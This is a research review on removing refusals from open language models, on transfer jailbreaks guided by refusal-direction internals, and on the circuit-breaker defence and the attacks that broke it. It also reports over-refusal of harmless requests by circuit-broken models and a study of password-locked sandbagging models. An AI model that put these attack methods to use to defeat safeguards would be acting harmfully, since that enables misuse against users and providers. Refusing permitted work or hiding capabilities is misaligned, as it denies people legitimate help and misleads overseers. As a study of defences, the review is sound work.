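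Refusal removal and harmful fine-tuning produce about the same level of harmful compliance. Fine-tuning led to more compliance on harassment and illegal activities, and refusal removal led to more on chemical and biological requests. Refusal removal scored slightly better on the benchmarks, but only in mathematics, where a small disturbance may matter more. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) argues that one slip in a chain of calculation can lead to a wrong answer ("abliteration" is the common name for refusal removal). But Volkov used abridged versions of the tests, so differences of one or two points probably mean nothing.

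Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them produced a harmful reply, so their figures overstate how many requests a single fixed edit would get answered.

The table has no row for skill. Experienced researchers ran these experiments, and they did not time a beginner on either route. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because the usual concern about refusal removal is that it helps beginners.

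Most of the figures also come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and refusal removal may not have the same advantage on newer ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared an older and a newer release in five pairs of models, the latest from August 2026. Young altered each model with several methods that remove directions and with one that searches for an edit without assuming any direction, then counted how many of 972 harmful requests it still refused. After direction removal, the newer release refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than the older one. After the search method, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more.

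Refusal removal has become harder on some new models but not on others. Only the increase in difficulty in the OLMo family exceeded run-to-run variation under both of Young's ways of estimating that variation. Where removal did get harder, safety training may not be the reason. Four of the eight larger models he studied have an architecture that rescales each layer's output in a way that leaves a direction edit incomplete. His results depend on an automatic judge that nobody has checked against human readers on altered models, and on a fixed search budget that a determined attacker could exceed.

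Fine-tuning limits how much any of this work can protect a model. If a new release resists direction removal, an attacker can fine-tune it instead, and Hossain and colleagues found no model that withstood fine-tuning.

### What refusal removal added

These figures allow a rough estimate of the marginal uplift from refusal removal. Dombrowski and colleagues calculate a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it answers by its accuracy on questions that test related knowledge. A model that refuses every dangerous request therefore scores zero, however much it knows.

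Volkov's data allow a version of the same calculation. Take his requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs as the measure of willingness, and general knowledge as a stand-in for ability. For Llama 3 70B:

- unaltered: 0.0714 × 0.7225 = 0.052
- after fine-tuning: 0.9643 × 0.7426 = 0.716
- after refusal removal: 1.0000 × 0.7284 = 0.728

Fine-tuning raises the score by 0.664, and refusal removal adds another 0.012, less than 2% of the gain from fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B scores 0.021 unaltered, 0.554 with fine-tuning and 0.550 with refusal removal. Judging by the percentages, the category held 56 requests, and the two methods differed by two requests on the larger model and one on the smaller. Refusal removal gives about zero uplift over fine-tuning in what the altered model will do.

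How much money refusal removal saves depends on which fine-tuning price it is compared with. If we treat the published ceilings as estimates, refusal removal on a 70B model cost about $5, compared with $200 for fine-tuning in 2023. The $195 difference overstates the saving, because the $200 also paid for making the examples and the $5 covers only computing. Compared with Volkov's fine-tuning price, published within weeks of the refusal-direction paper, refusal removal saved nothing and may have cost $2.50 more. Neither amount would stop anyone able to do the work.

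The remaining advantage of refusal removal is that it avoids the work of writing harmful training examples. Assuming, without a measurement, that each answer takes ten minutes to write, the 51 examples that Dombrowski and colleagues used would take eight and a half hours, or about a working day. This saving disappears for someone who uses a ready-made dataset, as Hossain and colleagues did. For a skilled user, then, refusal removal seems to save a few dollars and at most a day or two.

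The gain could be larger for an unskilled user, but this is an inference. According to Young, refusal removal now takes a few hundred prompts and one graphics processor, and fully automated tools are public. Someone who has never trained a model might manage that and fail at fine-tuning. But Volkov used techniques that were standard in the industry, and people have automated those too. A fair test would give beginners the same model and one afternoon, assign each of them one of the two methods, and count how many produce a working model.

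Such a test might still miss how most unskilled people get an altered model, which is by downloading one. Volkov points out that a skilled person can share the result of fine-tuning as a file of under 100 megabytes, which immediately strips the safeguards from any copy of the same model. A beginner then needs neither method. Refusal removal can help that beginner only indirectly, if it leads skilled people to publish more altered models, or better ones, or to publish them sooner. Volkov reports that a good version of Llama 3 70B without refusals took 20 days to appear, and the example he links to was, judging by its name, made by refusal removal. This hints that refusal removal may have sped up publication, but there is no record of how long a fine-tuned version would have taken.

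When they published the method, Arditi and colleagues wrote that it "marginally lowers the bar" for altering open models and does not substantially change the risk of releasing them. Researchers have an interest in finding their own work harmless, but the measurements support this estimate for skilled users. Nobody has shown whether it holds for unskilled users.

### Willingness and ability

Removing refusal makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, but doesn't teach it anything new. A sharp rise in attack success rates therefore doesn't show that the model has become more capable. In one study that Young cites, refusal removal raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, coding models with refusal removed complied with requests to insert vulnerabilities into software, but how often they succeeded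 depended on their size.

Dombrowski and colleagues studied this across two families of models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. They measured willingness to answer using 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They measured ability using a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge, and read the model's preferred letter directly from its probabilities so that refusals would not lower the score. The gap between the original model and the version with its refusals removed widened as models grew, because larger models can give more help once they stop refusing.

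Their measure is crude, as they acknowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random and agreed to everything would score 0.25, more than a knowledgeable model that almost always refuses. Multiple-choice accuracy is also weak evidence of whether a model can guide someone through practical work that goes wrong.

Unlike refusal removal, harmful fine-tuning can add abilities as well as reduce refusals, so the relevant evidence for the worst case comes from fine-tuning. The most thorough published example is OpenAI's work on its open-weight model gpt-oss, done before the model's release in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a well-funded attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of around seven figures in dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which reduced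 refusals to near 0% without harming its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology, with a web browser, and on hacking exercises.

One of their biology tests shows how refusal can mask ability. The released model scored zero because it declined to answer, but after the malicious training it exceeded the human expert baseline. The researchers attribute the gains on their biology tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to new skill, and they report separate results for a version trained only to stop refusing. The model remained worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

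Overall, the worst-case model fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues found a small gain in biology over other open models. On tests by the outside organisation SecureBio, their model scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

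That comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously train the other open models, so they compared the worst case of their own model with the ordinary behaviour of its rivals. A more serious concern is that OpenAI ran most of the tests itself while deciding whether to release the model. The effort was still unusual, as a month earlier Dombrowski and colleagues had found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their open models after removing the safeguards.

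The finding also depended on a comparison with models available in August 2025, and open models keep getting more capable. In *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update on technical safeguards, experts estimated that open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and that the gap was shrinking. Small gains can also add up over successive releases. If open models reach a dangerous level of ability, refusal will be a weak safeguard, but the refusal direction will have contributed little to that weakness, because fine-tuning alone can remove refusal.

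### How far stripped models have spread

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), researchers searched more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and identified 11,598 as uncensored. The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only 1,916 of the 11,598 (16.5%) as unsuitable for some audiences.

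These models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or roughly 179 million in total. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least 14% of the total, and a typical model must have far fewer downloads than the average. Download counts also don't measure how many people downloaded the models, since one person or automated system can fetch the same model many times.

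*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, who profiled 8,608 uncensored models and found that the most prolific 5% of producers had made 60% of them. This fits the idea that a small number of skilled people supply everyone else. The models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, which means many models shared as uncensored still refuse a good deal of them.

These counts are weak evidence about the refusal direction. "Uncensored" covers models altered by any method, including fine-tuning, and the growth began more than a year before the 2024 paper. Refusal removal may have sped up this growth since then, but totals like these don't distinguish its effect from the general growth of open models.

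There is much less evidence that people misuse uncensored models than that such models are available. The 2026 study found open-source applications built on them, including tools for generating malware and sexual content. A malware generator on a public site shows that someone wanted one and could build it, but not that the malware worked or harmed anyone. There seems to be no well-documented public case in which investigators traced a specific serious harm to a model with its refusals removed.

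That absence is only slightly reassuring. When someone runs a model on their own computer, its developer has no record of the use, so investigators would rarely learn which model a criminal had used or whether it had helped. Providers of closed models can search their own logs for abuse.

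## Whether refusal research made closed models easier to attack

People who use a closed model through its provider's service can't read or edit its activations, so they can't use refusal removal on it. Knowing how refusal works inside models could still help an attacker indirectly. They could develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model, guided by its activations, and then try it on a closed one, which is called a transfer attack. Refusal research has made closed models easier to attack if it helps jailbreaks transfer more often than they otherwise would.

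### Why a jailbreak might transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied why suffixes transfer in four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they generated 100 adversarial suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests.

The best overall predictor of a suffix's success was how far it pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction. The push is the request's score along that direction minus its score with the suffix added. In the earlier example with two numbers per token, the flagged prompt at (4, 2) scores 18. A suffix that moved it to (2, 3) would lower its score by 7 to 11, below the threshold of 13.5.

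The push also predicted success when Ball and colleagues tried suffixes from a Llama model on a Qwen model. So few suffixes from the Qwen model worked on the Llama model that they found no significant pattern. They tested no closed models.

Research has given real insight into why suffixes transfer, but using that insight helped an attacker very little in one experiment. When Ball and colleagues changed the search to favour suffixes with a larger push, the success rate on the Llama model rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, and two of the six did worse than the unmodified search.

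Jailbreaks may also transfer between models for reasons not specific to refusal. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer depends on how strong a jailbreak is on the source model and how similarly the two models represent text. Making the source more like the target increased transfer. Models that represent text similarly may share many weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without knowing anything about refusal.

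### What a convincing study must show

Most claims about transfer rest on comparing attack success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons often do not support the conclusions drawn from them, because the rates come from tests that are not comparable or that poorly measure what they are meant to. A study would have to meet four conditions to show that using model internals helped in attacking closed models.

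Testing whether refusal research made attacks easier requires a baseline attack that ignores the model's internals. The baseline needs the same budget of computing, attempts and tuning, because luck plays a large part in these searches. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran an ordinary suffix attack on Llama-2, once for each of 50 harmful requests. When they tried each suffix only on its own request, 34% worked. The best of the 50 suffixes worked on 88% of all the requests. That gain came from choosing among many attempts, with no knowledge of refusal, and it is larger than most of the gains that researchers credit to internals.

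The target must be a closed model with its production safeguards on, meaning the filters and developer instructions that surround the model in normal use. These safeguards can greatly change the result. Huang and colleagues report that one attack's success rate rose from 0% to 32% when they left out the safety instructions.

The grader must check whether the answer is accurate and specific enough to help someone cause harm, and not merely whether the model refused.

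Finally, the study must report which model it attacked and when. Providers retrain models and add filters, so a success rate measured one year may not hold the next.

### The gain over attacks that ignore internals

The strongest published evidence for the claim comes from Huang and colleagues. They searched for attack prompts on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, and one version of the search penalized activity along the refusal direction. They chose the best prompt on one set of 50 requests, then tried it on 50 new ones against closed models from OpenAI, without adjusting it to those models. They also ran a rival attack that reads activations through a classifier. The table gives attack success rates on the new requests, first for the single best prompt and then counting a request as answered if any of 50 prompts worked.

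| Target and number of prompts | Ignores internals | Suppresses refusal direction | Uses activation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one prompt | 56% | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, any of 50 | 70% | 86% | 92% |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 28% | 66% | 40% |
| o3-mini, any of 50 | 38% | 78% | 80% |

Both attacks that used model internals did better than the one that didn't, as expected if the claim is true. With 50 prompts, the attack based on a classifier did slightly better than the one based on the refusal direction. The benefit may therefore come from reading any relevant activations, and the finding about a single direction may not have been necessary.

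The size of the gain is uncertain. On GPT-4o, a single prompt worked on 28 of 50 requests when the search did not use internals and on 38 when it did. If we treat these as independent samples, the 95% interval for the gain is about 2 to 38 percentage points on GPT-4o and about 20 to 56 on o3-mini. These intervals do not include variation between searches, which Huang and colleagues found to be considerable.

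The search budgets may also have been unequal. The published settings give the paper's own attacks five times as many search steps as this baseline, although the larger figure may apply only to a variant that uses another search method. If it applies here, some of the gain in the table is due to longer searching.

In *Refusal Before Decoding*, published in May 2026, Collu, Conte and colleagues trained probes to predict refusal from activations partway through a model, with over 99% accuracy on held-out prompts. They then used the probes to score candidate jailbreaks without running the whole model each time. On Qwen-3.6-27B, the largest of their three models, this cut the search time per iteration by 72%, from 17.4 to 4.8 seconds, but the attack success rate was 82%, compared with 89% for the ordinary search.

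An attack's total running time depends on both the time per iteration and the number of iterations the search needs. The time saving would disappear if the probe-guided search needed about 3.6 times as many iterations as the ordinary search. Collu and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary search varied widely in both running time and number of iterations, which limits how precisely they can estimate the saving.

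Collu and colleagues also ran a control that other studies of this kind should copy. They reversed the probe's score, so that the search favoured prompts the probe scored as likely to be refused. On the two smaller models, the attacks still succeeded about as often, and they concluded that the search procedure accounted for most of the attacks' success. They believe the probe matters more on the 27B model, where probes on the earliest layer did badly and probes on later layers did much better. However, they didn't run the control on that model, where the case for using the model's internals is strongest.

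The transfer results in the same study are mixed. Collu and colleagues say that probe-guided prompts matched or exceeded the baseline's transfer "in several configurations". Across all 44 combinations of probe, source and target that they report, the probe-guided prompts transferred better than those from the ordinary search in 21 and worse in 23. Success depended heavily on the source model, as prompts developed on the smaller Qwen model transferred better in 12 of 16 comparisons and those developed on Llama in four of 16. An attacker who knew in advance which probe and source to use could benefit, but the study gives no reliable way to know. Every target was an open-weight model, so these results provide no evidence about closed ones.

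Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) attacked closed models in *NeuroStrike*. Using Google's open Gemma 3 as the source model, they trained a model to write jailbreaks and rewarded it for prompts that succeeded while keeping activity low in a small set of refusal-related neurons. The prompts worked 49% to 56% of the time on three Gemini models, compared with about 1% for plain harmful requests and 5% to 16% for handwritten jailbreaks.

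Neither comparison shows how much using model internals helped, since a trained generator would probably beat a fixed list of old jailbreaks without them. Wu and colleagues tested how much the neuron signal contributed only on Gemma, the source model, where removing it lowered the success rate from 73.2% to 65.3%. The gain on Gemini could be smaller than these roughly eight points.

Another of their results weakens their preferred explanation, that the prompts transfer because related models share refusal neurons. Prompts from the generator trained on Gemma worked 43.8% of the time on Grok-3-beta, a closed xAI model with no known connection to Gemma. Something more general than a shared family seems to cause much of the transfer.

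### Which models, and whether the answers were harmful

The two 2025 studies tested closed models that OpenAI, Google and xAI released between 2023 and early 2025. Earlier attempts had done much worse. *Don't Say No* (2024) describes an attack that suppressed refusals using a model's outputs rather than its activations. It transferred to GPT-3.5 but failed on the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini families, as did the older attack tested alongside it. The later attacks might have succeeded because they used internals, but they also started from different prompts and targeted different versions of the models. Huang and colleagues got 56% on GPT-4o with their baseline, so attacks had improved considerably for reasons unrelated to refusal research.

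Huang and colleagues also came across a production safeguard when they attacked o1-mini. A filter in OpenAI's service rejected some of their prompts before the model could answer. Of 2,500 attempts, the filter stopped 1,023, the model refused 939, and 538 (about 22%) succeeded. The best single prompt had a success rate of 54%. The rates would probably have been higher without the filter, as they note, but an attacker has to get past both the filter and the model.

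A high success rate on a general benchmark is weak evidence that an attack would work where the provider has tried hardest to stop it. These studies used general benchmarks, whose requests range from writing fake news to writing malware, while providers concentrate their strongest safeguards on a few severe harms. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies said that on one model the team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories.

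None of the studies checked whether the answers would help someone cause harm. Huang and colleagues relied mainly on Llama Guard 2, and Wu and colleagues on its successor, both of which label answers safe or unsafe. Huang and colleagues argue that Llama Guard 2 undercounts successful attacks because it missed harmful answers in foreign languages and some fake news. But the information in an answer labeled unsafe may still be wrong or easy to find elsewhere.

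The choice of grader also affected the measured success rates. On a second benchmark, Huang and colleagues scored their attacks with both Llama Guard 2 and the benchmark's own classifier. The two graders' scores differed by up to 15 points, and neither grader was consistently stricter. On GPT-4o, the single best prompt scored 44% with one and 56% with the other. That 12-point gap is more than half the 20-point gain they attribute to the refusal direction on the same model.

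Collu and colleagues checked their automatic judge against human judgment more carefully. A person rated 100 answers without knowing the judge's verdicts and reached the same verdict on 98. However, the judge received at most the first 150 tokens of each answer, or roughly a hundred words. That is enough to tell that a model has begun to comply, but rarely enough to tell whether it would have given complete and accurate instructions.

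### What attackers can do without internals

The more serious problem for the claim is that attackers can learn a lot from a closed model's own responses. Wu and colleagues compared their attack, which is guided by model internals, with three that adjust their prompts using only the target's replies. The best of these attacks succeeded 73% to 86% of the time on the same three Gemini models, compared with 49% to 56% for theirs. The other two did worse, at 8% to 55%.

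This is also true of systems with dedicated safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's attack on deployed classifiers required only knowing whether the system had blocked each request. Davies reported that his team had jailbroken every model it tried, although the time rose from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. He attributed the increase more to investment in dedicated safeguards, such as separate classifiers, than to better models. He did not say what access his team had, so we can't assume the times reflect black-box methods alone.

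A closed model's outputs and blocks might be more useful to an attacker than another model's internals because they come from the system under attack, including its filters. An open model is only a stand-in and usually has no filters around it. Knowing how it refuses may help an attacker overcome the closed model's own refusal training, but that knowledge offers little help against a separate classifier trained on different data. A successful attack has to defeat both the refusal training and the classifier.

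Reading a model's internals may still help an attacker avoid notice. Wu and colleagues point out that they prepared their prompts without contacting the target, which gives the provider less chance to detect the attack. An attacker who learns from blocked requests has to send many suspicious ones first, and the provider can watch for them and close the account. But the neuron signal is only part of that advantage, because an attacker could also prepare prompts on an open model without reading its activations.

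Refusal research probably made some transfer attacks more effective against closed models from 2023 to early 2025. The best evidence is the gain Huang and colleagues found over their own baseline, but that gain is uncertain and applies to models without the strongest current safeguards. To answer the question for newer systems, one team would need to attack a current closed model with and without knowledge of refusal internals, on the same budget, and have experts judge the answers. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

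Access to open models' internals could become more useful to attackers if those models become better stand-ins for closed ones. Wu and colleagues chose Gemma because Google builds it with an architecture and training approach similar to Gemini's, and Angell and colleagues found that similarity between models predicts whether attacks transfer. A company that releases an open-weight relative of its closed model may therefore give attackers a better model to practise on, even if the open model is too weak to be dangerous itself.

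## Circuit breakers, a defence trained on internal representations

Refusal training leaves a model able to write the harmful answer, so a jailbreak only has to stop the refusal. Circuit breakers train a model so that its output becomes incoherent when it starts to write a harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), several of them at the security company Gray Swan AI, introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*.

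Circuit breakers come from representation engineering, the practice of reading and altering a model's activations to control its behaviour. They owe little to the discovery of the refusal direction, and Zou and colleagues mention sending harmful activations towards a refusal direction only as future work. Their method needs examples of harmful text and assumes that a model writing a harmful answer uses the same activations whatever attack prompted it. If so, blocking those activations also blocks attacks that nobody has invented yet.

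### How the training works

Training uses two sets of text. The first, the circuit breaker set, contains harmful material. Zou and colleagues had a model without refusals write short harmful requests and answers, then dropped any example that closely resembled a test question. For Llama-3, they removed the requests and kept the answers, because the model already refuses most such requests and would rarely produce the harmful activations if it read them first.

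The second, the retain set, contains text the model should keep handling as before. It includes ordinary conversations, harmless questions that look dangerous and, for Llama-3, examples of correct refusals.

The trainer then runs two copies of the model on the same text. One copy stays frozen. The other learns through a small set of added weights, the same technique that Lermen and colleagues used to strip refusals. Call the frozen copy's activation for a piece of text h(x) and the learning copy's activation g(x). For harmful text, training minimises the rerouting loss:

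L₁ = max(0, cos(h(x), g(x)))

Here cos is the cosine similarity. At the start the copies are identical, so the loss is 1. Suppose a token of harmful text has the activation (4, 2) in the frozen copy. If training moves it to (2, 3) in the other copy, the cosine falls to 0.87. If training moves it to (−1, 2), at a right angle to the original, the cosine is 0 and so is the loss. The activation then has no component along its original direction, and later layers lose the signal they would have used to continue the answer. Without the cut-off at zero, training would keep pushing until the activation pointed the opposite way.

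For text in the retain set, training minimises the distance between the two activations:

L₂ = ‖h(x) − g(x)‖

If a harmless token's activation moves from (2, 3) to (2, 2.5), this loss is 0.5. It is zero only when the activation's direction and length are both unchanged.

The total loss at step t of T is c₁L₁ + c₂L₂, where c₁ = α(1 − t/2T), c₂ = αt/2T, and α sets the overall strength. For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150, so the weights on the two losses start at about 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 each. Early training mainly disrupts harmful processing, and later training puts more weight on preserving benign behaviour. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

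When attacked, a model trained this way often begins a harmful answer, then produces nonsense before it reveals anything useful. In one test, researchers wrote the opening of a harmful answer for the model, and its activations shifted while it was reading that opening. When they disguised a key word in the same opening for a second model, the activations shifted only after that model had started writing.

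### The original results

Zou and colleagues ran ten tests on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, using HarmBench requests. One test used the plain requests and nine added attacks. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for five of the tests and the average of all ten, followed by measures of the defence's side effects.

| Measure | Mistral | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
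|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Optimised suffix | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Activations altered to suppress refusal | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Optimised embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| Conversation quality, out of 10 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
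| Average of six ability tests, % | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Harmless requests refused, % | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Before its first layer, a model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker who can set embeddings directly is not limited to real words, which is why Zou and colleagues call this an "unrealistically strong threat model".

The test that altered activations is the most relevant to refusal research because it resembles refusal removal. In that test, the ordinary Llama-3 complied with 91.2% of harmful requests, and the version trained with circuit breakers complied with 8.7%. A defence that does not depend on refusal should withstand this kind of attack, because suppressing refusal leaves the rerouting in place.

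Zou and colleagues also tested a Mistral model that other researchers had trained against optimised suffixes. Suffix attacks succeeded against it 7.8% of the time, slightly less often than against circuit breakers, but attacks that started the model's answer for it succeeded 46.9% of the time. Its conversation score was 6.00, and it refused 10.6% of harmless requests.

The method also cut the success rate of adversarially altered images against a model that reads images, from 91.0% to 14.3%. When an attacker forced Llama-3, acting as an agent with tools, to begin with a tool call, it complied with 82% of harmful requests before circuit-breaker training and 14% after.

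In a less prominent experiment, Zou and colleagues tested whether the model needed altering at all. They trained probes on the same two data sets and stopped the answer whenever a probe flagged a token. They set the threshold so that the probes refused about as many harmless requests as the circuit-broken model. Over five tests, the average attack success rate on Llama-3 was 32.6% without a defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a probe made from a small neural network, and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The linear probe therefore achieved 80% of the reduction that circuit breakers did. The attackers did not know about the probes, so these figures probably overstate the probes' effectiveness.

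The paper already contained some warnings. Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations, and they chose their training settings using fixed attack examples. When they trained Llama-3 on only one category of harm, its robustness in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training category, though Mistral generalised better.

### Re-evaluations in the summer of 2024

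Within days of Gray Swan releasing the code and models, researchers at Confirm Labs published *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. They found that the circuit-broken Llama-3 refused 38.5% of a sample from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 4% for the original model. Refusals rose even though the retain set included harmless questions that look dangerous, which were meant to prevent this.

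That is a much larger increase in refusals than the original paper reported. One of the post's authors, commenting as tbenthompson, then checked 200 harmless requests from WildChat, the real conversations that Zou and colleagues had used. The refusal rate there rose only from 5.5% to 9% (11 to 18 refusals). Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, refused 20% of the WildChat sample but only 9% of the OR-Bench one. After reading the WildChat refusals, tbenthompson concluded that most had little to do with danger. Claude, for instance, declined to write fiction about copyrighted characters. OR-Bench, by contrast, concentrates on harmless requests that an overcautious safeguard is likely to refuse.

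The over-refusal also complicates the robustness figures. Lowering a probe's threshold makes it catch more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and training a model to be more cautious has a similar effect. tbenthompson described making a model "more jumpy" as the easiest way to catch more attacks. Some of the fall in attack success must come from this added caution. It can't explain all of the fall, because the circuit-broken model also resisted attacks much better than the adversarially trained Mistral, which refused harmless WildChat requests more often.

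Researchers at Confirm Labs also attacked the model. They argued that the original attacks had all searched for prompts that made the model likely to begin its response with one kind of opening, such as a cheerful agreement to help. They searched for a different opening instead, which worked on the example they tried, and called this a moderate vulnerability. Their second attack, which used white-box access and was guided by the model's activations, broke the model easily even when the prompt had to be fluent text.

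Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding test with a stronger attack of the same kind. Their attack success rate was 100% on both models, where Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% and 15.7%. They acknowledge doubts about how realistic access to embeddings is, and that other models fail the same test. A customer of a closed service cannot supply embeddings. But Zou and colleagues had included the test to represent the worst case, and the defence gave no protection against the stronger attack.

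### Whether a harder attack counts as success

Participants in the online discussion of the Confirm Labs post disagreed about the results. One researcher objected that the team had found its alternative opening by trial and error on a single request, then counted success on that same request. The researcher cared about how much work the defence added, and thought even a fourfold rise in the number of runs needed per success would be a very strong result. tbenthompson replied that the opening was only the fourth one tried. Another participant thought a single failure was informative, because a security method has to hold in the worst case.

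The original figures allow a rough estimate of the added work. If each run of the suffix attack succeeded independently at the measured rate, an attacker would need about two runs per success against the ordinary Llama-3 (1/0.445) and 40 against the circuit-broken one (1/0.025). Requests differ in difficulty, so the true ratio could be quite different. More importantly, the estimate applies only to this attack, and an attacker who finds a better one may again need only a couple of runs.

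Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not secure in the cryptographic sense if it can be broken with a fixed amount of ordinary computing, such as a day on a cluster of graphics processors. That is right as a definition, but delaying an attacker can still help the provider of a closed service, who can notice repeated attempts and close the account. Delay helps much less with open-weight models, and the published circuit-breaker experiments used small open-weight models.

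### Human attackers over several turns

Most automated attacks try to succeed with one message, whereas people can hold a conversation. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses. The red teamers could chat with the models but could not see activations or output probabilities. Up to three of them worked independently on each of 240 HarmBench requests, with 30 minutes each, and human reviewers and a language model checked the answers they obtained.

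The red teamers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against Cygnet, Gray Swan's own model, which combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. In the original paper, the average attack success rate against Cygnet over the ten tests was 0.8%. The red teamers had less success against the plain circuit-broken Llama-3, although it had done worse than Cygnet against automated attacks. Automated tests and human red teaming can therefore rank models in opposite orders.

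Successful attacks took an average of 13.9 minutes against the plain circuit-broken model and 16.5 against Cygnet, not counting time spent on failures. Every model tested had some defence, so the experiment can't show how much time circuit breakers added. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks needed more than one turn. Zou and colleagues had made no claim about multi-turn conversations, but most chat services allow them, so a defence limited to single messages doesn't cover normal use.

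Even these results may not carry over to the most dangerous subjects. When Li and colleagues tested a different defence on technical biology questions, their red teamers, who had no biosecurity training, found 30 minutes too short and got unlimited time instead.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Circuit breakers were among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested in 2025. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attack it thought most likely to work against each defence. The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differ and several of the defences target prompt injection.

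| Kind of defence | Attack success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; 98% for RPO |
| Further training of the model | 100% for circuit breakers and StruQ; 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| A separate filter | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check unknown to the attacker | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

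Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, and MetaSecAlign had a reported rate of 2%. Against MELON, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of how the defence works and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

The attacker used to test circuit breakers was a language model that learned from its own attempts. It had the published description of the method and received scores based on the defended model's output probabilities and a harm classifier. This was more access than Li and colleagues' red teamers had, since a chat service can withhold those probabilities, but it did not include the model's activations. The attacker could make five attempts in each of 32 sessions per request. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to fool the scoring system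 without obtaining a harmful answer.

The same study included a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every defence they faced, though the competition did not cover circuit breakers. The researchers also compared people with the automated search on a subset of scenarios. People succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. An automated attack that fails is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

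### Why the defence failed

Published attacks show clearly that circuit breakers fail, but less clearly why. The most likely reason is that the founding assumption is only partly true. Training reroutes activations similar to those produced by the harmful examples, so an attacker needs only one way to get harmful text that produces different activations. The experiment on categories of harm supports this explanation, since Llama-3's protection weakened as requests became less like the training examples. The multi-turn result also supports it, because a request spread over several messages looks unlike anything in a set of short harmful answers.

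Nasr and colleagues give a related explanation. They group circuit breakers with defences that train a model on existing attacks, and point out that in image classification such training failed against new ones. Having an attacker search for new failures during training did work there, within limits. Zou and colleagues would reject the grouping, with some justice, because their method trains on harmful text and uses no particular attack. But the criticism still applies, because the harmful examples were fixed before training and the training included no search for inputs that evaded the rerouting. Adversarial training on internal features adds such a search.

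*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied models that conceal an ability until they receive a password. A single edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability in a model without circuit-breaker training. In models with that training, the same edit recovered none of it, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The researchers attribute this to the model rerouting its activations each time it processes text, so that later layers undo any fixed change made earlier. They add that stronger attacks, tailored to each input, do break circuit breakers.

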